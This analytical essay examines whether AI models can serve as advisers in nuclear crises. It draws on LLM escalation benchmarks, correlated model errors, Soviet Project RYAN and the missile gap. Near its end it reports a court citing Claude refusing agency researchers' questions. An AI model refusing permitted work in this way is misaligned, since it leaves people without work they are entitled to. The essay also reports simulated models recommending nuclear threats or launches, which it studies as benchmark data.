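| United States | 9.6% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| India | 11.2% | 6.0% | 16.3% |
| Israel | 11.2% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4% | 19.6% |
| Britain | 13.8% | 8.5% | 22.4% |
| France | 16.8% | 9.0% | 26.6% |
| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8% | 28.1% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9% | 34.6% |
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% | 55.0% |

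Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model chose to use a nuclear weapon in as many as 2% of its answers.

The United States got the most aggressive advice in the earlier benchmark and the least nuclear advice in this one. Different models and scenarios may explain the contrast. The models could also have learned to associate the United States with frequent use of conventional force but few nuclear threats. That fairly describes both its recent record and how many Americans see it, so the results cannot show whether the models learned from the record or from the self-image.

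North Korea raises the same problem. Its government often makes nuclear threats, so a high rate may be accurate. Pakistan refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first, India has promised not to, and the models' advice to the two differs accordingly. Jensen and colleagues decline to call these differences bias because they have no neutral standard or answers from human experts to compare with. They did see the models reason from official policy. In a small sample that they read closely, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. American planners can look up that promise themselves, but it doesn't show whether China would keep it while losing a war over Taiwan, which is what they want to know.

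Zhipu's GLM advised North Korea to make or carry out a nuclear threat in 55% of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude did so in 14%, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to Pyongyang's behavior. Individual models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

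Still, the choice of state affected the rate more than the wording did. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, while the gap between the United States and North Korea was more than 21 points. The models do represent states differently, but nobody has checked whether those representations are more accurate than the views of a president's advisers.

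### Chinese models and American models

There is only poor evidence that AI models reflect the worldview of the country where they were built. If they did, Washington could learn something about Beijing by asking a Chinese model.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about moral values and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like the Americans. On one questionnaire, the World Values Survey, a model's country of origin affected how closely its answers matched people's about a tenth as much as whether those people were Chinese or American. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made its answers only slightly more like those of Chinese people. The questions were meant for ordinary people and covered matters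 such as divorce and the death penalty. Haslett and colleagues could not use the survey's questions about security and political regimes because Chinese answers were missing, so the study provides little evidence about how Chinese leaders regard force.

In the nuclear benchmark, the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, but another Chinese model, Baidu's ERNIE, chose them least. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to where the developers are based. Jensen and one of those colleagues, Yasir Atalan, had been less careful a few months earlier. In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written ahead of the two presidents' meeting in May 2026, they warned that Chinese models had worrying tendencies and that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. In the later paper, DeepSeek recommended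 nuclear use in 0.75% of its answers.

The commentary drew on an earlier round of the study with seven models, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. The later paper also did not support a second warning, that DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to advise states to build nuclear weapons. Every model advised against it at least 99% of the time, and no two models differed significantly. People evidently find it tempting to attribute a Chinese model's answers to its nationality, as they do with a Chinese leader's decisions.

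### The language of the question

Language can change a model's advice even when no real country is involved. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same crisis in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, thirty times each. Each model advised an invented state, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with its rival, Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, Beta could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention morality or civilians. In one version, Alpha was already certain to win, so a strike was unnecessary.

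In that version, Claude Sonnet launched 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. Gemini Pro launched 53% of the time in English and 13% in Japanese. Five other models showed no such drop, and some launched nearly every time in every language. Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The language of the prompt made much less difference.

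Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is shaped by the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and found that Claude brought up the moral cost of a strike more often in Japanese. But Claude never launched in French either when victory was certain, so Japanese history can't be the whole explanation. The English figure is also fragile, since ordering Claude to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. Japan was not in the scenario, so Claude's restraint in Japanese came from something in the language or the training. An analyst who questions a model in Chinese to learn Beijing's view may likewise get answers that reflect Chinese-language writing in general, not the leadership's thinking.

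Studies that ask models about China itself disagree on how prompting in Chinese affects the answers. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, put 1,200 questions to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and found the most bias in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, and almost none in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty, reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, and that several Western models did worse in Chinese. The studies used different questions and scoring, which may explain the contradiction. Switching languages changes the answer in ways an analyst can't predict.

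### Possible remedies

Developers could give an AI adviser more of the adversary's own writing, such as military textbooks, speeches and journals in Russian or Chinese. This would help with facts and expose the adviser to arguments that never reach English-speaking readers, for instance between officers who disagree about when to threaten nuclear use. But governments control what their strategists publish, and official writing often gives the reasons a state wants others to hear. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Johnston found that Ming officials used Confucian language that treated war as a last resort, but favoured attacking the Mongols whenever they were strong enough. A model that learned from the Confucian texts would have predicted the wrong policy.

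Telling the model to take on a nationality is easier and probably worse. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), researchers had models judge rival national accounts of historical events and, in one version, told them "You are a Chinese patriot". That is a fair test of how far a prompt can push a model, but it would be a poor way to prepare for a crisis, because Politburo members have particular careers, rivals and information, and patriotism is only one thing they share. It would be better to ask the model for several accounts of the same decision, say from an officer, a diplomat and a party official responsible for the economy. This follows from Johnston's point that a society has more than one strategic culture. The accounts could still be stereotypes of people in those roles.

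Area specialists can catch errors that a general staff officer would miss, such as a quotation out of context or a doctrine that Beijing has dropped. They are also the most likely to notice when a model is repeating a foreign cliché. But specialists have their own schools of thought, and if they choose the sources and correct the answers, the AI adviser's output will tend to reflect their views. They may also share a national stereotype with their colleagues.

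A government could also download publicly available Chinese models and run them on its own computers, without sending secrets to China. If an American and a Chinese model disagreed about how Beijing would react, that would be a useful warning against certainty. The Chinese model's answer could still differ from Beijing's actual reaction. Haslett and colleagues note that Chinese regulations require models to embed socialist values, so developers have to consider what the government wants the public to hear. Agreement between the two models would be weak evidence, since they may have learned from much of the same text.

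None of these measures answers Johnston's objection that a cultural explanation can fit any outcome. Specialists could answer it by writing down, before a crisis, what each account of the adversary rules out. For example, if an AI adviser describes Chinese leaders as patient, it should have to name the kind of hasty move that would count against that description, and staff should trust the description less if Beijing makes such a move.

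## Inherited assumptions and missing evidence

The third premise of the case for AI advisers is that a model's errors differ enough from the staff's to expose what the staff missed. An adviser that repeats its specialists' views cannot satisfy this premise. Whether a model can expose what the staff missed depends partly on why they missed it.

### Ignored, misread and never collected

Intelligence agencies sometimes leave reports they have collected out of their analysis, misinterpret them, or fail to collect the evidence at all. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found examples of each in its 1990 review, which criticized the American estimates of Soviet fears in 1984.

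The ignored evidence included signs that Soviet leaders were worried. From 1982 the FBI noticed that Soviet intelligence officers in the United States were trying harder to obtain American military plans. In 1983 and 1984 it saw a marked increase in Czechoslovak efforts to detect preparations for war. This information never reached the agencies' joint analysis. Double agents also reported that Warsaw Pact services had changed what they were looking for, but nobody connected their reports with the national warning system's list of signs to watch. Software that searches files and groups reports by subject could have brought this evidence together quickly if the agencies had given it access.

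Some of the neglected evidence concerned American forces. During the Able Archer exercise, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, but most officials described the exercise as a test of command and control and therefore plainly unthreatening. Many officials told the board that they could not match secret American activity with the Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. An AI adviser with both sets of records could have matched them by date. Such a comparison may be the easiest way for a machine to show a president how his own side looks to the adversary, because it doesn't require a theory of what the adversary is like.

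A model is less reliable when the problem is misreading the evidence. Analysts knew about the Soviet reaction to Able Archer and dismissed it as an exercise, while admitting they had not been able to examine it thoroughly. A model could have compared the reports with each rival explanation, as the board wanted analysts to do. But if its files held a hundred papers about Soviet propaganda and two about Soviet fear, it would probably have rated propaganda as more plausible, as the analysts did.

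No model can supply evidence that nobody has collected. The board found that the United States knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions. Analysts later wavered between believing in the war scare and dismissing it, but nobody ordered a comprehensive effort to learn more. A model could have pointed out the gap and drafted questions for diplomats and spies to investigate. It could also have made things worse by answering those questions itself, without evidence.

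### How a framing gets into a model

An AI adviser that works from finished intelligence receives the conclusions of analysts who have already set aside the reports that didn't fit. A model that summarized the 1984 estimates would have had no alternative explanation of Soviet behaviour to report.

Giving the model raw reports is better, but earlier judgements affect those too. The board quotes an earlier review that blamed "perseveration", a British term for letting early judgements affect later ones. According to the review, the habit also narrowed what the agencies asked their collectors to look for, so an analyst's view one year can influence which raw reports exist the next.

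The wording of a question can have the same effect. "What does Moscow hope to gain from its propaganda about war?" presupposes that the talk of war is propaganda, and a model will usually answer the question as asked. An analyst could leave open whether it is propaganda by giving the model the same evidence and asking for every explanation that fits.

A list of warning signs is based on prior assumptions about how an adversary would prepare to attack. A machine that watches for those signs will report them more thoroughly than people could, but it will not report developments that the list leaves out. The best-documented example comes from the Soviet Union.

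### Project RYAN and its computer model

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. According to the board, the KGB reportedly told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance without such a model. The KGB called the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and used it mainly to identify moments when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first.

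The database had more than 40,000 weighted elements. The board never saw the individual elements, which reportedly came from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data. The state planning committee contributed classified figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

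| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant to the KGB |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage of the review refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of that point. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, or that the model was tied to military plans.

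Such a score depends heavily on the weights. Suppose an invented model has only two elements, heavy industry, where the Soviet Union stands at 90% of the American level, and computing, where it stands at 10%. If industry counts for 80% of the total, the Soviet score is 74, which is better than desirable. With equal weights, the same figures give 50, and if industry counts for 30%, they give 34, well below the critical threshold. A committee that chose its weights by asking what had won the last war would have had no way to check whether they suited a nuclear war.

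The KGB analysts' more important assumption was that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive superiority. No figure on labour or currency reserves could test that, so a score of 45 measured Soviet weakness, not Ronald Reagan's intentions. Soviet leaders may not have noticed the difference. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that an apparently scientific model appealed to them, though it could not establish how far the scores influenced the Politburo.

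The archival documents do not confirm the scores or give any weights. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, met East German colleagues in Berlin. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), written by East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, describes a system still under development. The KGB had only just set up a division for the problem and assigned it 50 of the 300 posts earmarked for RYAN, and it was revising its research plans to evaluate incoming reports in real time. Another record, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, quotes Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, as saying that "no central or principled decisions" on RYAN had been made yet.

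These accounts are compatible if there were two systems, an established one that scored the balance of power and an unfinished one that handled reports from the field. Miles's finding that RYAN was nowhere near operational would then apply to the second system. But the scores still rest on the board's mostly secret sources. According to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, the defector Oleg Gordievsky also described a large computer model that weighed military, economic and psychological factors, but placed it in the Ministry of Defence.

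There is better evidence that the fear behind the project was real. In a study of the war scare, the CIA (1997) judged that it was closer to the truth to see the scare as genuine than as disinformation. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that concern about the risk of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in autumn 1983.

### The signs on the list

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war, and ordered them to look for signs of a surprise attack. According to the board, a new KGB institute had to finish its instructions for officers abroad by November. It asked for more time and didn't get it, and some field officers thought the haste produced badly conceived requests. The instructions later grew into a catalogue of 292 entries.

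Some entries in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) are sensible. Moscow had good reason to watch for the president and his family suddenly leaving for a nuclear shelter, or for crews taking warheads out of storage and handing them to combat units. Jones, who co-wrote *Forecasting Nuclear War*, thinks the full catalogue makes the programme look more rational than Gordievsky's shorter list did.

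Many other entries are weak evidence of an attack. KGB officers had to watch for large numbers of official cars in the White House car park, officials working on Sundays or coming home early from holiday, and former presidents arriving in Washington. Any of these could happen in a budget dispute, so they are even weaker evidence than the alert in the worked example. Another entry covers American press statements that Soviet policy has become more aggressive and that the United States must take countermeasures. Such statements would also appear if Soviet policy really had become more aggressive.

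The East German secret police, the Stasi, later added opposite developments as signs, so almost anything NATO did could count as one. Its *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) lists both decreases and increases in transit travel between West Germany and West Berlin. Western intelligence services could arouse suspicion by becoming more active, or by keeping to their usual routine when the Stasi expected them to do more.

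On a long list of warning signs, some are likely to appear at any time, even if each one is rare. The Stasi reported that it covered 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77%. If each of those had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight (an invented figure), its officers could expect to see about 11 of them each fortnight when nobody was planning an attack. The list also favoured signs that were easy to see. In the same report, the Stasi admitted that there was no reliable way to monitor the adversary's strategic nuclear forces, which would have carried out much of the strike.

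By 1984 the KGB had noticed part of the problem. Shapkin told the East Germans not to be deceived by the number of indicators, and to list only steps indispensable for a surprise attack. He added that about a third of Western nuclear forces stood at high readiness all the time, so an attack might not require many of the listed steps. Watching for the listed signs would therefore produce false alarms and could miss a real attack.

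### What London sent to Moscow

In February 1983, KGB headquarters ordered its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers in London who worked on the assignment believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing for war. The board reports that they partly blamed their own office, which had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters.

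Headquarters in Moscow wanted evidence of blood drives, so the London office reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the head of the London office had an officer send a top-priority cable, marked as having strategic importance, about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. The information came from a British newspaper. The same month a junior officer sent an urgent message after listening to the BBC. London's reports normally did not name their specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell a spy's report from a newspaper story.

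Gordievsky, who worked in that office, called this a vicious circle. Headquarters asked for alarming reports, officers supplied them, and headquarters grew more alarmed and asked for more. The United States may have contributed unintentionally. The FBI noted that American agencies had let some double agents pass on material that Moscow could interpret as a sign of plans for a first strike.

A modern AI system with the same instructions could have filled in the catalogue far more completely, for example by counting cars at the White House every hour and finding every blood drive in Britain, and would have sent Moscow more signs. It could have helped more by working out how often each sign appeared in normal times, because the Stasi held that unusual events mean something only when compared with a continuously monitored normal situation. But the most valuable information in London was that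 the officers didn't believe their own reports. The reporting form had no place for that, and software reading the cables in Moscow could not have discovered it.

The pressure eased, and by early 1985 KGB officers no longer took the threat of surprise attack seriously. When the acting head of the London office raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow, the friend replied with a Russian obscenity. Yet the KGB kept compiling monthly summaries of possible attack preparations, and those published by Schaefer and colleagues run until April 1989.

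### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Moscow had allies whose intelligence services might have corrected it. But according to Wolf, the East Germans decided after the talks with Shapkin to revise their catalogue in "strict congruity" with the KGB's. After that, a match between an East German report and a Soviet one mainly showed that both services used the same list. The West had a similar problem. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* argues that Australia's main assessment agency repeated the American view that the Soviet Union was confident of its superiority, while Soviet leaders feared that the balance had turned against them.

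A second opinion adds less when both sources tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same question, which is called correlated error. Suppose several analysts estimate a number, such as how many missiles an adversary could launch in a day. Their estimates have no consistent bias, and each analyst's error has a variance of 1, meaning that the average squared error is 1. The correlation between any two analysts' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

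When n analysts average their estimates, the variance of the average depends on how correlated the estimates are. If each estimate has a variance of 1 and each pair has a covariance of r, the variance of the average is the sum of the n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n², which simplifies to r + (1 − r)/n. Adding analysts shrinks only the second term. If r is 0.6, the average of ten estimates has a variance of 0.64, and no number of analysts could bring it below 0.6.

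The table shows the effect of adding one more source, as accurate as any one of those ten analysts. The left column gives the correlation between the new source's errors and each analyst's, and the middle column assumes the best possible weighting.

| Correlation with each analyst | Variance of the combined estimate | Best weight for the new source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (an eleventh analyst) | 0.636 | 9% |
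| 0.5 | 0.61 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 33% |
| 0 (fully independent) | 0.39 | 39% |

Adding an eleventh analyst of the same kind reduces the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, by only about 0.3%. Adding an independent source instead reduces it by about 22%, more than any number of extra analysts could. Even an independent source with a variance of 112, and so a typical error more than ten times as large as an analyst's, would help as much as the eleventh analyst.

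That result depends on giving such a source only about half a percent of the weight. Suppose instead that an independent AI adviser makes errors twice as large as an analyst's, so its variance is 4, and a president gives it as much weight as the whole staff. The combined variance is then 1.16, nearly twice the staff's and higher than a single analyst's. With the best weight, 14%, the same adviser would have reduced the variance to 0.55. An independent source therefore helps only if the president judges its quality roughly correctly.

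The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it for advisers in nuclear crises. The correlation may be higher on the most important questions. For example, analysts who disagree about details of Soviet forces can still share the same belief about Soviet intentions.

### When several models agree

A government that consults several language models may not get independent opinions, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer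 or a similar design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. So a government that replaces its models with better ones may get fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more alike across models.

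The 60% measures only how often two models pick the same answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used as r in the formula. Some of the overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which might fool people too. The tests also had answer keys, which a crisis doesn't.

Agreement between two AI models is weak confirmation when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the second model is wrong half the time when the first is wrong, that falls to about 88%. Agreement then justifies raising confidence by about 8 percentage points instead of 14. If the second model repeated every mistake of the first, their agreement would add nothing.

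The 2026 studies of simulated crises did not report how often models share errors, but some of their results suggest that they may. In Payne's tournament, models from three companies all avoided every option for making concessions, though real leaders have sometimes made them. The eight models in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark almost always advised states against building nuclear weapons. The models were giving advice, but an analyst who treated their agreement as a forecast would have been wrong about every state that has built these weapons, including Pakistan and North Korea.

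Models probably share errors because developers train them on much of the same text and reward similar kinds of answers. Giving them all the same briefing adds another source of shared error. If five models read the same mistaken intelligence report and agree with it, the government still has only that report as evidence.

### Keeping the errors apart

Staff could give an AI adviser the raw reports and dissents and ask for its estimate before showing it their own. The model would be less likely to repeat the staff's view, but it would also lack whatever the analysts had correctly worked out. Staff could then compare the two estimates and check which reports accounted for the difference.

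A government that recorded everyday forecasts by a model and by its own specialists to compare their accuracy could also calculate how often both erred in the same direction. A model that was slightly less accurate than the specialists but wrong on different occasions might be more useful than a more accurate one that made its errors when they did.

A new source of evidence is often more independent than another reader of the existing files. The U-2 photographs of October 1962 corrected the September estimate because the camera's errors did not depend on what analysts believed about Khrushchev.

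## The organizations that build and supply the adviser

U-2 photographs could correct the September estimate only if the plane flew over the right part of Cuba. The missiles were in the west of the island, and officials who feared losing a plane had kept flights away from there for weeks. Even an independent camera depended on the people who chose its route, and an AI adviser likewise depends on the organization that runs it.

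Graham Allison and Morton Halperin argued in a 1972 article on bureaucratic politics that government decisions come out of bargaining between officials who are each responsible for part of the problem, rather than being made as one person would make them. They argued that an official's position tends to follow from his job. They also described "action channels", the established procedures that determine who takes part in a decision, when, and with what advantages. An AI adviser that drafts the options would be part of such a channel, and so would the office that maintains it.

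In the same year, Stephen Krasner objected that the president picks most of these officials and can overrule them. Evidence from the Cuban crisis partly supports both views. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to attack, as their jobs would suggest, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was an early advocate of the blockade.

An organization's interests can shape an adviser deliberately, when someone chooses a setting because of the answers it produces, or unintentionally, when an agency builds the adviser from the information it already collects. The unintentional slant is harder to catch because each step looks like ordinary work.

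### What agencies count

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied one such routine in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions during the Carter presidency, Reagan's second term, and Britain's dealings with Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

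Yarhi-Milo attributes her findings partly to expertise. Missiles and army divisions are hard to hide and stay in known places, so agencies can count them year after year. There is rarely direct evidence of what an adversary wants, so agencies judge its intentions from the military forces they know best. Leaders, she argues, pay more attention to vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leader, and may ignore a concession that required real sacrifice if it doesn't fit what they already believe. Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether leaders or agencies were right, and her cases concern judgements formed over years, so they are only suggestive about a crisis.

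An adviser built from an intelligence agency's files would know a great deal about weapons and would tend to infer intentions from them, as the KGB's computer score did. Its errors would probably differ from the president's, which come from personal impressions, but resemble those of the agency's briefers. Presidents already hear from these briefers, and leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Keren Yarhi-Milo*. A chatbot that speaks as the foreign leader might get more attention because it is more vivid, even if it adds no information to the briefings.

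### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched the first satellites. American agencies then spent four years arguing over how many such missiles Moscow would build. Their joint estimate of August 1960, published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, gave three possible Soviet programmes, and the members of the intelligence board disagreed about which was closest to the truth.

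| Member of the board | Soviet launchers expected by mid-1963 |
| --- | --- |
| Air Force | 700 |
| State Department, Joint Staff and the defence secretary's assistant for special operations | Between 400 and 700 |
| Director of Central Intelligence | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 200 |

The agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were producing missiles. They had seen no training of missile troops and could not positively identify any launch site apart from the test range. So they argued from Soviet strategic thinking and production habits, which left plenty of room for each service's assumptions. The Air Force thought Soviet rulers would want enough superiority to force their will on the United States or destroy it. The Army replied that the lack of evidence was itself important, and that disregarding it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

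The Air Force flew the bombers and was building most of America's land-based missiles, so a large Soviet force would justify a larger Air Force. In all its dissents in the document, it estimated Soviet strength higher than the others did. It expected more bombers, a launcher for every missile, and growth at the same rate through 1965. But the Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet force suited them. Self-interest can therefore explain the low figure as easily as the high one, so it doesn't show who was right. The Army's case was better because it rested on the absence of something the others had also failed to find.

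A small group with members from the three services, the CIA and the National Security Agency had already looked at the launch sites. According to a declassified Department of Defense history, the group concluded in April 1960 that the test range was the only operational site, although the estimate at the time projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. In September 1961, the agencies used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet force had 10 to 25 launchers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates definitive proof to a satellite mission late that year.

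Later counts put the Soviet force in mid-1963 at roughly a hundred launchers, so even the Army and Navy estimates were about double the actual number. The services disagreed enough that their range of estimates seemed likely to include the true figure, but it didn't. British analysts, working from very similar raw intelligence, estimated intercontinental missiles more accurately but shorter-range ones less accurately.

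The estimates had political effects that their writers did not control. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) admits that the estimates "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects but denies that they caused the crisis. It blames the shock of the Soviet launches and public comparisons of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agencies did not make these comparisons or publish their figures, but both defenders and critics of the administration used their conclusions in public.

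### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

Seven years later, the American military command in Saigon and the CIA disagreed about the size of the Communist forces in South Vietnam. The command's figure was just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought the total was about twice that. Much of the gap came from part-time village militias, which the command wanted to leave out because many members were old, very young or unarmed and could not mount an attack. The CIA's analysts answered that the militias laid many of the mines and booby traps that were killing Americans.

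Each definition had some merit, but the command had another reason for its choice. In August 1967 Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, cabled Washington that a total of more than 420,000 would lead reporters to a gloomy conclusion, when the command had been projecting an image of success. The CIA gave way, and the November 1967 estimate put the military force at between 223,000 and 248,000 and gave no number for the militias.

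Two months later, Communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. The offensive made the command's view that the enemy was shrinking hard to believe. It didn't prove Adams right, because the militias probably played little part in the attacks, and historians still argue over his totals.

An AI adviser working only from the official database would have found nothing wrong, because the figures were consistent with their own definitions. If it also had the captured documents, it could have calculated the total under both definitions and shown how much of the apparent progress came from the choice between them. But the command controlled much of that information and had a stake in the answer.

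### Who owns the best adviser

Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that owning the adviser will give an agency power. An AI system reflects its developers' assumptions, even when they don't mean it to, so the Defense Department's system might give different recommendations from one built elsewhere. The departments with the most money are likely to build the most capable systems. They argue that if the Pentagon has the best one, it could gain influence in a crisis at the expense of the other agencies.

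The Pentagon spends much more on AI than the State Department does. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) lists two awards to the AI company Anthropic, one of up to $200 million from the Pentagon and one of $18,960 from the State Department. The Pentagon figure is a ceiling and the State Department may buy AI in other ways, so the ratio of more than 10,000 to one exaggerates the difference. It still suggests that the Pentagon will have more engineers to connect a model to its files.

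Money may matter less for the model, because any department can rent a commercial one. The remaining advantage is in classified data, computing and staff who know the system. Even then, the agency with the better system won't always win the argument. The Energy Department's expertise did not settle the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002, and influential agencies with poorer systems might likewise sideline a good adviser. Chivvis and Kavanagh's prediction is most plausible in a short crisis, when an agency that can produce a complete set of options in minutes will set the terms of discussion before anyone else has a draft.

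### Settings that favour the owner

The owner first decides what the adviser can read. In 1960, a model with only the Air Force's list of suspected launch sites would have had many sites to reason about, but the results of searches at those sites would have given it reason to doubt that they were launch sites.

Objectives can shift an answer without changing any evidence. Suppose analysts think that the Soviets will have between 200 and 700 launchers, with every number equally likely. If developers penalize a model equally for guessing too high and too low, its best answer is 450. If they penalize each launcher it misses four times as heavily as each launcher it imagines, its best answer is 600, which has an 80% chance of being too high. (Adding one more launcher to the estimate pays off until the chance that the truth is higher has fallen to a quarter of the chance that it is lower.)

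A general has good reason to prepare for the worse case, and the Army did so openly in 1960. It believed the Soviets had started the year with only an emergency ability to launch a few missiles, but thought it prudent to plan as if the first operational missiles were in place. But a model trained with the lopsided penalty would report 600 to a president who had asked for the most likely number.

Default prompts are standing instructions that the model receives before any question, usually without the user seeing them. An owner could tell the model to think about de-escalation, an instruction that calmed the simulated countries in Elbaum and Panter's wargame, or to preserve military credibility. Neither instruction is improper, but a president who compares advice from two systems needs to know which instructions each one received.

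The owner also chooses the tests. A Pentagon strategy memorandum issued in January 2026 bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" (Defense One, 2026). R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the order to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying. It also quotes a critic who thought the deadline unrealistic for so hard a problem. Objectivity can be tested on questions with known answers, but a benchmark on questions such as whether Xi Jinping is frightened would have to rely on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

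According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the same memorandum calls for suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the department wants to remove "blockers" in areas including testing. If the department replaces the model every few months, no model will be in use long enough to build up a record of forecasts about a foreign leader.

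Finally, the person who presents the output could choose which answer to show, because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, as they did in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark. An officer could run the question several times, bring the president the answer that suited his branch of the military, and truthfully say that the model had produced it.

### The companies

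Commercial suppliers have their own interests, including revenue, reputation and avoiding scandal. The department's January memorandum told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers' policies would not restrict military applications. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks, asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass domestic surveillance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejecting the government's final offer on 26 February 2026 while promising a smooth handover to another supplier. The next day Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate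 the company a supply-chain risk.

The department made its two designations under different laws, and courts have disagreed about them. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's free-speech rights. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

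Neither exception concerned advice in a crisis, but the appeals court's reasoning is relevant to it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and accepted that the department reasonably feared a refusal during operations could cost lives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

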